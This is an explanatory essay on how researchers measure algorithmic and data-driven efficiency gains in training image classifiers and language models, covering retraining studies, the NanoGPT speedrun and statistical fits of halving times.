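# Efficiency trends in image recognition and language models

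## Measuring efficiency and recognising an exponential trend

Training efficiency describes how much computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. It has improved quickly in both image recognition and language modelling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching a well-known 2012 image classifier took 44 times less computation by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. People often combine such figures into a single trend, a steady exponential decline in the computation required, and liken it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years.

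How fast efficiency has improved, whether the rate was constant, and what caused the improvement are largely separate questions. A fifty-fold gain over seven years could come from dozens of small changes or a single invention, and it could arrive steadily or within a few months.

### What researchers count

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running examples through the network and making small adjustments to the parameters to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

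For image classifiers, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the passes the network needed to reach the target. For language models, the usual shortcut is C ≈ 6·N·D, where C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Both counts cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it.

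Measuring efficiency also requires a measure of performance. In image recognition the standard benchmark is ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs. From 2010 a yearly contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program returns five labels for each photograph, and its answer counts as correct if any of the five matches the one official label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The share of correct answers is top-5 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is stricter and counts only the label in which the program has most confidence. The looser rule makes sense because a photograph can show a dog, a sofa and a lamp while its official label names only the dog. Both rules ranked the contest entries in the same order, so the organisers kept top-5.

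AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the contest in 2012 with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Five years later the winning error was 2.25%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts a trained person's error at about 5%, so by then the contest had little left to measure. Researchers can still use such a benchmark by fixing the accuracy and measuring how much computation it takes to train a newer network to reach it. Hernandez and Brown fixed top-5 accuracy at 79.1%, the score of an AlexNet they had retrained (the contest entry scored 83.6%).

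In pretraining, the first stage of their training, language models learn to predict the next token of ordinary text rather than match official labels. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it after the first three words. The average score over every token in the test text is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, while a probability of one tenth, equivalent to guessing among ten equally likely words, gives 2.30.

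In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, treats pretraining as the training of a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, the part of post-training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. A trend in pretraining loss therefore does not capture much of what users notice in a new model.

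### From the scaling law to the efficiency gain

Loss falls as training compute grows, and over wide ranges it falls so regularly that a short formula fits it. Researchers call the formula a scaling law. Its simplest form is

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that remains however much compute a developer spends. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) identifies it with the entropy of natural text: after "I really like", plenty of words are possible, and no predictor can know which one the writer chose. The constant A sets how far above the floor a model sits at a given amount of compute, and the exponent a sets how quickly extra compute closes the gap. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

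log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

which is a straight line with slope −a on a graph whose axes are both logarithmic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another, so the law is a local fit and nothing like a theorem.

The exponent is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which used an earlier version of the formula without a floor, put it at about 0.054. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 12%, and halving the loss takes nearly 400,000 times the compute. A modest improvement in method can therefore save a lot of compute. A change that lowers the loss by 3.7% without using more compute has the same effect as doubling the training compute.

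This exchange rate is what the efficiency gain expresses. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C, and a new method reaches the same loss with C/g. The efficiency gain is g. If the gain is the same everywhere on the curve, the new method's scaling law is

L = E + A·(g·C)^(−a)

so a developer who spends C gets the loss that the old method would have given for g·C. The product g·C is the effective compute. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, draws the change as a sideways shift: the whole line of performance against compute moves left by the factor g.

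The same essay uses "software progress" for efficiency gains from better algorithms or better data. Many papers call both "algorithmic progress", which can be misleading because data may well account for more of the gains. Patel and Han (2026) reach that conclusion for small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

Studies usually report the speed of efficiency gains as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed for fixed performance to fall by half. If the halving time is T months, the compute needed halves 12/T times a year, so efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year.

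| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | about 100× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | about 180× |

Small differences in estimated doubling time compound, so efficiency that doubles every eight months grows almost twice as much over five years as efficiency that doubles every nine months.

### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

An efficiency gain lowers the number of operations that a result requires. It is separate from the price of an operation and the size of a developer's budget. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that budget and hardware price performance, measured in operations per dollar, determine training compute, which together with algorithmic efficiency determines performance.

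Suppose a developer spends $1 million on a training run and, four years later, spends ten times as much on another. If chips double their operations per dollar every two years, roughly the pace that Pilz and colleagues report, each dollar buys four times as much compute, so training compute grows 40-fold. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 16 months, it halves three times in four years, an eightfold efficiency gain. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 10 × 4 × 8 = 320. The cost of repeating the original result would fall by a factor of 4 × 8 = 32, to about $31,000, but only the factor of eight would come from the efficiency gain.

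Dollar figures for falling training costs overstate the efficiency gain unless they are adjusted for cheaper hardware. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a drop of at least 200-fold. Pilz and colleagues cite a nine-month halving time for the compute needed to reach that accuracy, which implies an efficiency gain of about 40-fold over four years. Combined with a four-fold drop in hardware costs, this gives 160-fold. The result is close to the observed drop, but partly by luck, because other factors also affect dollar costs. Hernandez and Brown mention cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the chips. They describe a contest in which entrants cut the cost of reaching one ImageNet target from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, far faster than any estimate of efficiency gains in image recognition.

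The multiplication can also be applied to the largest training runs. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in these runs' compute between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They rightly called this part of their paper speculative, because the factor of 25 came from small image classifiers. The product is correct only if the same factor holds for training runs that were vastly larger and often did not involve images.

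### When a decline is a steady exponential

A quantity declines exponentially if it shrinks by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary graph the result is a steep drop that flattens out. A logarithmic axis gives equal factors equal distances, so that the step from 1,000 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 10, and there the same decline is a straight line. In symbols, if the compute needed at the start is C₀, then after t months it is C₀·2^(−t/T). The base-2 logarithm of that is log₂C₀ − t/T, a line that falls by one unit every T months. (The scaling law also gives a straight line, but with compute on its horizontal axis. Here the horizontal axis is the calendar.)

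Two measurements cannot show that a trend is exponential, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two points. If a task's compute requirement falls 64-fold in six years, it may have halved every year, or a single invention in the third year may have produced the entire reduction. A researcher who has only the first and last measurements will compute a halving time of 12 months in both cases. Extending the trend for another six years is reasonable only if the requirement halved every year.

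Intermediate points help if there are enough of them. Epoch AI warns that trend lines through only a few models are very noisy, and that some have implied efficiency gains of 30,000-fold per year, which is implausible.

A steady trend should have the same rate across different periods, performance targets and scales of compute.

Computing a separate rate for each period of the record can show whether the trend has changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss in OpenAI's published record fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A single line from the first model to the last would match neither rate. Loss also falls when developers use more compute, so the change is not yet evidence that efficiency gains sped up. A statistical fit can hide such a change if it assumes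 a constant rate. Ho and colleagues assume in their main formula that effective model size and effective data each grow at one constant exponential rate over the whole period, so their fit estimates the best single rate for each without testing whether that rate was constant.

The choice of performance target matters because a method can reach a low standard faster yet be no better at reaching a high one. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning rate schedule, which controls the size of parameter updates during training, many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy with two to four times less compute, but their final accuracy barely changed. The same change would therefore count as a sizeable efficiency gain if measured only at the low target, and as almost none if measured only at the end of training. A halving time for one target should be compared with the halving time for at least one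 harder target before it is used to represent the field.

Scale is the most awkward of the three, since it can produce a smooth trend without any new ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the single number g with a function f(C): a new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. If both methods have the same exponent, f is constant and the two scaling lines are parallel. Now let the old method have constants A₁ and a₁ and the new one A₂ and a₂, above the same floor. Setting the two losses equal gives

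f(C) = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) · C^(1 − a₁/a₂)

and when the new exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute. With exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, for instance, f grows as C^0.2, and every 100,000-fold increase in compute multiplies the efficiency gain by ten.

Suppose researchers find that one new method and nothing more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If the reference budget C grows at that pace, the measured gain over the old method rises by about a third each year (4.1^0.2 ≈ 1.33), which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Measured against the new method, progress over the same years is zero. A laboratory with a flat budget would have a one-time gain and no trend.

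This check overlaps with the one on performance targets, because on any single scaling curve, reaching a stricter target takes a larger training run. But varying the target among published models does not show whether a larger gain came from newer methods or from larger budgets. Separating the two requires training the old and new methods side by side at several sizes, which quickly gets expensive at the sizes that matter most.

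## Retraining to a fixed target with less compute

The claim of a steady exponential decline in the compute needed to reach a fixed target comes largely from Hernandez and Brown, who trained a series of published network designs from scratch until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. This method measures efficiency gains more directly than any other, because every network trains on the same images and stops at the same target. Its weakness is that researchers nearly always use an old, easy target, because retraining at the frontier costs too much.

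### From AlexNet to EfficientNet

AlexNet needed 90 epochs, or passes through the training photographs, to reach the 79.1% target. For most of the 15 later designs, Hernandez and Brown ran public versions written for PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. They used the suggested settings with very little tuning.

AlexNet uses about 0.77 billion operations on each photograph. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, uses 0.39 billion and reached the target after four epochs. Every epoch contains the same 1.28 million photographs, so that number cancels and the efficiency gain is

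(0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4) ≈ 44

Total compute fell from about 2.7 × 10^17 operations to 6 × 10^15. These totals are three times the product of operations per photograph, number of photographs and number of epochs, apparently because they include the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter.

After AlexNet, five designs in turn held the record for reaching the target with the least compute. OpenAI published a list of these designs with their dates, which can be used to calculate a halving time for each step.

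| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Operations per photograph (billions) | Gain over AlexNet | Halving time since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× | |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× | 47 months |
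| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× | 13 months |

Over the full 84 months, the compute halved about five and a half times, or once every 15 months (Hernandez and Brown give 16). Halving times for the individual steps vary widely, from 3 months to 47, partly because of when the models happened to come out. MobileNet and ShuffleNet appeared eleven weeks apart, after two and a half years without a new record. Combining the steps to those two models, and also the last two steps, gives halving times of 13, 15 and 21 months. These are fairly even, perhaps with a little slowing, but they depend on which steps are combined, and six points are too few to show whether the rate was constant.

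In March 2017, GoogLeNet was still the design that needed the least compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy, and anyone extending the earlier trend would have concluded that it had broken. Four months later, progress was slightly ahead of the trend. In the meantime, researchers had designed networks for accuracy rather than low compute. ResNet-50, from 2015, reached AlexNet's accuracy in 8 epochs, but it used five times as many operations per photograph as AlexNet, so it needed about twice GoogLeNet's compute. VGG-11 ended up far more accurate than AlexNet but took 1.4 times AlexNet's compute to match it. The compute needed to reach the target fell again when other researchers set out to build networks small enough for phones, so the curve partly reflects when people cared about efficiency.

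The models in the series reduced training compute in different ways. GoogLeNet cut the number of epochs elevenfold but used more operations per image. ShuffleNet used very few operations per image but trained for three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet. EfficientNet used a moderate number of operations per image and the fewest epochs of all.

Hernandez and Brown offer a tentative account of the causes. They credit GoogLeNet's factor of 4.3 to sparsity, meaning that each unit in the network connects to fewer others. They credit the remaining factor of 5.8 in ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain to batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. An automated search over designs may explain most of EfficientNet's further factor of 1.8.

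These savings can't simply be multiplied together. The inventors of batch normalization reported a 14-fold saving from it alone, more than the 5.8-fold saving left over for both inventions, though they used a different network and a different target. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, the network did not learn. They ran few such experiments, and they warn that the inventors they relied on had reasons to emphasize what was new.

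### How firm the 44 is

The measured gain depends a good deal on when AlexNet's training stops. The last 28 epochs raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. The halving time changes much less, from 15 months to 17, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain.

The learning rate schedule mattered more. Under the standard schedule, which first cuts the learning rate after 30 epochs, many of the later networks reached the target at exactly epoch 31. The timing of that cut, rather than the design of the network, largely determined how much training they needed. A smoother schedule removed this effect and reduced compute two- to fourfold. Without that saving for any of the later networks, the total gain would have been 11- to 22-fold, with a halving time of 19 to 24 months.

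EfficientNet's point at the end of the line is also less certain than the others. Its developers supplied the epoch count, and they used one epoch of warm-up (initial training at a low learning rate) instead of the usual five. The count was only four whole epochs, so one more would have made the gain 36-fold and one fewer would have made it 59-fold.

Hernandez and Brown still think the 44-fold estimate is more likely too low than too high. Of the models compared, only AlexNet was heavily tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to that target improved its efficiency 2.1-fold without any new idea. They also left out savings from less precise arithmetic and fuller use of the chips, which counting operations doesn't measure.

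Their largest omission is AlexNet itself. No earlier program had reached its accuracy, so the series begins just after what may have been the biggest gain. They suggest that such first-time achievements might be worth a factor of 100 or more. That is a guess, and retraining can't test it, because a system from 2011 can't be retrained to an accuracy it never reached. A retraining series therefore measures how fast the compute needed for a known result falls, which could be quite different from how fast new results become possible.

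### Harder targets and other tasks

Hernandez and Brown also looked briefly at whether the rate held for a harder target than AlexNet's accuracy, the 92.9% top-5 accuracy of ResNet-50. They report that a larger EfficientNet reached it with a tenth of the compute about four years later, a halving time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level, and took it as a sign that the choice of target matters less than they had feared. However, later statistical work found that the choice does change the rate.

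The 17-month halving time may be unreliable. OpenAI's list gives the compute of the two networks as 17 and 0.75 in the same units, a ratio of about 23, but the next column lists only a 10-fold reduction. If the compute figures are right, the halving time is closer to 11 months.

Other tasks gave faster rates:

| Task | Comparison | Gain | Interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq to Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
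| English–French translation | GNMT to Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, a team video game | OpenAI Five to its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took about 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. The smaller version of the Transformer, a 2017 design that nearly all language models have since adopted in some form, matched Seq2Seq's translations a fifth of the way through its training run of 3.3 × 10^18 operations. It therefore reached the same quality with about 61 times less compute.

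Each row compares only two systems, so no row can show whether efficiency improved at a steady rate. Both translation rows end at the Transformer, so they measure the effect of the same invention. Hernandez and Brown separate the Go and Dota rows from the others because each follows one research group improving its own system. The Dota row is especially unreliable because the game's publisher changed the rules about every two weeks during the ten months of the original training, while the rerun could train on the final version from the start. The table does support the conclusion that 16 months was a slow rate by the standards of the time.

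OpenAI announced the same year that it would keep the list up to date and invited other researchers to submit new records. The last entry is still EfficientNet, from May 2019, and nobody seems to have extended the ImageNet retraining series since. A rate that people often cite as current for image recognition therefore describes a period that ended more than seven years ago.

### Image contests

Public training contests use the same design, except that the entrants do the retraining. The organisers fix the task and the target, and the entrants compete to reach the target in less time or for less money. In DAWNBench, which began in 2017, the cost of reaching one ImageNet target fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60.

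The target was roughly ResNet-50's accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to reach it fell only tenfold over about four years. Even if the DAWNBench entrants had captured that whole reduction, savings that an operation count doesn't measure would have to account for the remaining factor of 18. The gap is probably widest early in a contest, when the first entries leave a lot of waste to remove.

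People also compete to set training speed records on CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. This work matters here mainly because it helped develop Muon, a new training method that later became one of the most successful ideas in the best-known speed contest for language models. Keller Jordan, who runs that contest, worked out many of Muon's details while trying to set CIFAR-10 records.

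### The NanoGPT speedrun

That contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, whose results are much more closely spaced in time than those in the ImageNet series. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces the rules. Entrants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text is 3.28 or lower. A loss of 3.28 is about as good as guessing among 27 equally likely tokens. Entrants may change almost anything except the text and its order. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show statistically that the average loss meets the target.

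The target is the loss that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached in May 2024 when he reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. His reproduction took 45 minutes to reach it. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported that the time was down to 6.7 seconds by 28 October 2026. That is a 400-fold fall in 29 months, or a halving every three and a half months on average.

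The average describes almost no part of the record:

| Period | Record time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2024 | 45 to 24.9 minutes | 5 months |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | 24.9 to 3.0 minutes | 5 weeks |
| January to July 2025 | about 3 minutes | almost no change |
| July 2025 to May 2026 | about 3 minutes to 81 seconds | 9 months |
| May to October 2026 | 81 to 6.7 seconds | 6 weeks |

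*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the end of the flat stretch, when the record time fell from 3 minutes to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The May 2026 figure is from *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). Brunborg's record cut the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a nearly sixfold speedup. Measured in halvings of the time, that single record accounts for 30% of all the progress since the contest began.

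METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from, and the results help explain why the first winter was so fast. Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, rested on an idea that originated in the contest. Most of the others adopted techniques already in use elsewhere. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30%, largely by switching to a newly released software tool for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones.

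METR attributes the 31-fold total gain up to March 2026 to imported ideas (a factor of 6.7), adapted ideas (3.0) and new inventions (1.6). The contest started from a five-year-old design and its entrants spent the first eight months catching up, so their pace in those months is a poor measure of how quickly the field was making discoveries.

After that the improvements became small and regular. In a second analysis in July, METR (2026) found that no record after the 19th had cut the time by more than 8%. From interviews with two leading entrants, it estimated that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, and that this stayed about the same as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR says the hours are guesswork and leave out a lot of thinking and reading. Still, this looked like the steadiest efficiency progress anyone had documented, at least per hour of effort. Within four months,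 however, the record time had fallen twelvefold.

In May 2026, djdumpling and two classmates at Yale set one of those small records by trading a lower loss for less compute. They found a small correction to the attention layers that slightly lowered the final loss. The contest doesn't reward a loss below the target, so they shortened the run from 1,440 training steps to 1,410. With the correction, the model still met the target, which the old method missed at 1,410 steps, and the shorter run saved 0.5 to 0.7 seconds.

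Differences of that size are close to the limits of timing precision. The previous record was about 81.8 seconds, but a version of the record code from about the same time took 85.9 seconds on H100 chips that the students rented from another company. That 5% gap is larger than the improvement in most of the late records. The contest has also changed its timing rules once, in early 2025, when new rules on what entrants could leave untimed added almost four seconds to a three-minute record without any change in the method. Neither problem matters for a 400-fold trend, but both make it risky to draw conclusions from any single month.

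### Time against operations

The speedrun measures seconds on fixed hardware, whereas Hernandez and Brown counted operations. Fixing the chips removes the effect of cheaper hardware, which distorted the DAWNBench costs. But time still depends on factors that an operation count leaves out, including how busy the chips are, how long they wait for one another, how fast text arrives from storage, and how much faster the chips run with less precise numbers. In October 2024, sharing Muon's extra work among the chips and installing a newer version of PyTorch cut the time from 15.2 minutes to 12.0 over two records. An operation count based on model size and the number of tokens would not have changed.

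Such changes explain little of the total, at least up to early 2026. By the start of 2025, the training time had fallen 15-fold and the training text had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Since the model stayed about the same size, the number of operations must have fallen by a similar factor. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach used AI systems to estimate the operations behind each record and reached the same result for the contest as a whole. Everything other than fewer operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

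That is a net figure. The two records from October 2024 together give a factor of more than 1.1, so other changes must have saved operations without saving as much time. The starting code was also already well optimised in 2024. For the years before that, Gundlach compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with that of Karpathy's 2024 reproduction, adjusts for cheaper chips and fewer operations, and finds a remaining factor of a little over two. The inputs are uncertain enough that the true factor could be close to one.

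Untimed preparation has started to matter more as training runs get shorter. Before the timed run begins, software has to translate the training program into efficient instructions for the chips, which took about five minutes the first time in early 2025. That is minor next to a 45-minute run, but preparation could take many times longer than a 6.7-second run, so entrants can gain a great deal by moving work out of the timed part. Gundlach expects overheads like data loading to take up a larger share of the total as times shrink, and recommends tracking operations and tokens instead of time.

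Gundlach also converts the contest's results into a long-run rate. The contest started from a GPT-2 design, so the 30-fold gain up to early 2026 can count as the progress of the seven years since GPT-2. That is 1.6-fold a year, or a halving time of about 17 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for images. METR cites a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill with a similar result.

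The match supports only cautious conclusions because the rate depends heavily on the end date. If operations fell as much as training time did, the full 400-fold fall averages about 2.2-fold a year from early 2019 to October 2026.

The rate also depends on whether improvements in data count. The speedrun holds the text fixed, so it excludes gains from better text. Gundlach roughly estimates that better data, and better use of it, would multiply the 30-fold gain by another ten, which again gives about 2.2-fold a year.

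Willison (2026) quotes a note in which Karpathy compares the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 in 2019 with the $73 he needed in January 2026 to beat its score on a set of 22 tests. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, which includes gains from data along with everything else. Gundlach estimates that operations per dollar improved about 11-fold between 2019 and 2024. Dividing by that leaves a reduction of about 55-fold, or a halving about every 15 months, though this still includes gains from fuller use of the chips.

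### What small models can hide

All of these language figures come from models that are tiny by current standards. Results from small models can be misleading, because a technique may help only at small sizes or only at large ones.

The contest's organisers expect some of the winning techniques not to scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. They ran one test, using the October 2024 method to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. The model matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of commonsense sentence completion and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold saving. At the usual size, the same method was then about three and a half times as fast as the starting code. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that most, but not all, of the gain carried over to the larger model. Gundlach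 also finds similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small models.

The second problem is that short training runs may rule out methods that would help in longer ones. This is harder to see because failed methods leave no record. The Yale students tried several newer optimizers (the procedures that turn errors into parameter updates), and all of them failed. These optimizers build up running averages during training. One averages over tens of thousands of steps, so a run of fewer than 1,500 steps ends before it can help. The students thought some of these optimizers might still do well in a longer contest.

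*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports the same pattern from controlled tests on small NanoGPT models. Improvements that should work at any scale together raised efficiency by up to 3.5-fold. Others, which the study had classed as dependent on large amounts of compute, made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. Speedrun participants would have discarded them. If the most important advances are of this kind, a contest with a fixed small target will understate progress at the frontier.

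Methods developed in small-scale training contests can also work for large models. The optimizer Muon came out of contests on tiny photographs and a 124-million-parameter language model, and the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, have since adopted it.

Brunborg's sixfold gain is more doubtful. It comes from giving the model hints retrieved from n-grams, short runs of consecutive tokens. A model that trains for seven seconds has little time to learn which words commonly follow which, so the hints may replace learning that a large model completes very early in training. They would then save a roughly fixed amount of compute instead of reducing it by a constant factor, and that amount would be a large share of the speedrun's compute but a negligible share of a training run that lasts for months.

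## Statistical estimates from published image and language models

Using published results is much cheaper than retraining old networks. Researchers record the training compute, training data, date and score of every model they can find, then fit a scaling law in which a later year improves the score as extra compute would. The two best-known halving times for the compute needed to reach a given score, nine months for image classifiers and eight months for language models, come from such fits. Both fits assume that efficiency improved at a constant rate, so they provide little evidence about whether the rate was constant.

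### Treating time as extra compute

With no floor under the loss, the simplest formula of this type is

ln L = k − a·ln C − b·t

where L, C and a have the same meaning as in the simple scaling law, t is the date in years and k is a constant. The coefficient b captures how much better newer models do with the same compute. One year lowers ln L by b. Multiplying the compute by e^(b/a) would do the same. The compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every

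T = (a/b)·ln 2 years

T depends on the ratio of a to b, so an error in either coefficient changes the estimate. If a and b are both 0.05, T is about 8 months. If the true value of a is 0.10 but the fit gives 0.05, the estimate of T will be 8 months instead of 17, unless b is also underestimated by the same proportion.

Estimating a and b separately requires models from the same year with different amounts of compute, and models from different years with the same amount. Too few published models fit either description, because developers tended to adopt better methods and increase compute at the same time.

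### Nine months for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this method to roughly a hundred classifiers tested on ImageNet. They took at most three models from any paper. They left out later reimplementations of older designs, which might benefit from newer software, and models designed by automated search, which seems to exclude EfficientNet, the last record holder in the retraining series. They estimated compute either from a network's design and number of epochs or from chip time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. Their figure for AlexNet is 4.7 × 10^17 operations, 1.7 times the one Hernandez and Brown used, so the compute estimates are uncertain even for the most famous network in the collection.

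Their formula predicts top-1 accuracy P, written as a fraction:

P = σ(u)·σ(v)

u = α₁ + α_year·(year − 2012) + α_compute·ln(compute)

v = β₁ + β_year·(year − 2012) + β_data·ln(data)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which converts any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of AlexNet's. Because the two factors are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. When both factors are close to 1, the error rate is roughly the sum of a compute term and a data term, as in an ordinary scaling law.

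| | Constant | Effect of one year | Effect of one unit of ln(compute) or ln(data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute factor (u) | 0.889 | 0.159 | 0.154 |
| Data factor (v) | 1.783 | 0.019 | 0.063 |

For AlexNet in 2012 only the constants remain, and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856 = 0.607. The network's real accuracy was about 63%.

The halving time follows from the two coefficients in the top row. Halving the compute lowers u by 0.154 × ln 2 = 0.107. Each year raises u by 0.159, so progress makes up the loss in 0.107/0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. The published figure is 8.95 months because Erdil and Besiroglu used bootstrapping: they refitted the formula to many random resamples of their collection and took the mean of the results. The middle 95% of those results ran from 3.55 to 25.4 months.

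The estimated growth in efficiency ranges widely, from 1.4-fold to tenfold a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, lies just inside the low end of that range, so the fit doesn't firmly establish that algorithms outpaced it.

The same paper also gives the rate as an expansion of effective compute by 101% a year. This is a continuous growth rate, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^1.01, or about 2.7, each year, rather than doubling.

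The effect of a year in the bottom row is too small to distinguish from zero. Newer methods used compute more efficiently, but there is no clear evidence that they also used each photograph more efficiently.

### Dividing the credit

A formula with separate terms for time and compute can also be used to estimate how much each contributed to the improvement. There is no single correct estimate, because the effect of one depends on how much the other has already changed.

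For a 2017 network trained on the same number of photographs as AlexNet but with 100 times the compute, the fitted formula predicts an accuracy of 79.5%, up from 60.7%. If the date is changed first, it adds 12.5 percentage points and the extra compute then adds 6.3. If compute is changed first, it adds 10.5 points and the later date then adds 8.3. The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint result, is each factor's average contribution over both orders. The average attributes 10.4 points (55%) to algorithms and 8.4 points (45%) to compute.

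Erdil and Besiroglu did this for 11 pairs of well-known networks, with data as a third factor. Two of the rows follow image recognition from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and from there to ViT-e, a very large image classifier with a Transformer design:

| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change in data |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

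Across the whole set, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The shares hardly change when the calculation uses log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) instead of percentage points.

The share attributed to algorithms is smaller in the later comparison, but this isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because the formula assumes the same amount of progress every year. Under that assumption, the share can fall only if compute and data grew faster or if accuracy was closer to its ceiling.

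### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the rate Hernandez and Brown found depends heavily on the accuracy they chose. With an easy target, more compute soon brings old designs up to the required level, so algorithms seem less important. With a hard one, an old design might never get there. They estimate that the choice can change the halving time about tenfold:

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
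|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

These figures appear to come from the fitted formula, which helps explain the last row. With AlexNet's 1.28 million photographs, the data factor in 2012 is 0.856, which limits accuracy to about 86% however much compute is used. Near that limit, using data slightly better saves an enormous amount of compute, so the 20-day halving time reflects the shape of the formula more than the pace of research.

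Excluding that row, the halving time in the table shortens by only 13% as the accuracy target rises from 60% to 80%. At AlexNet's accuracy, it is a little under 8 months, about half the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining, so a low target can't be the main reason the two studies differ.

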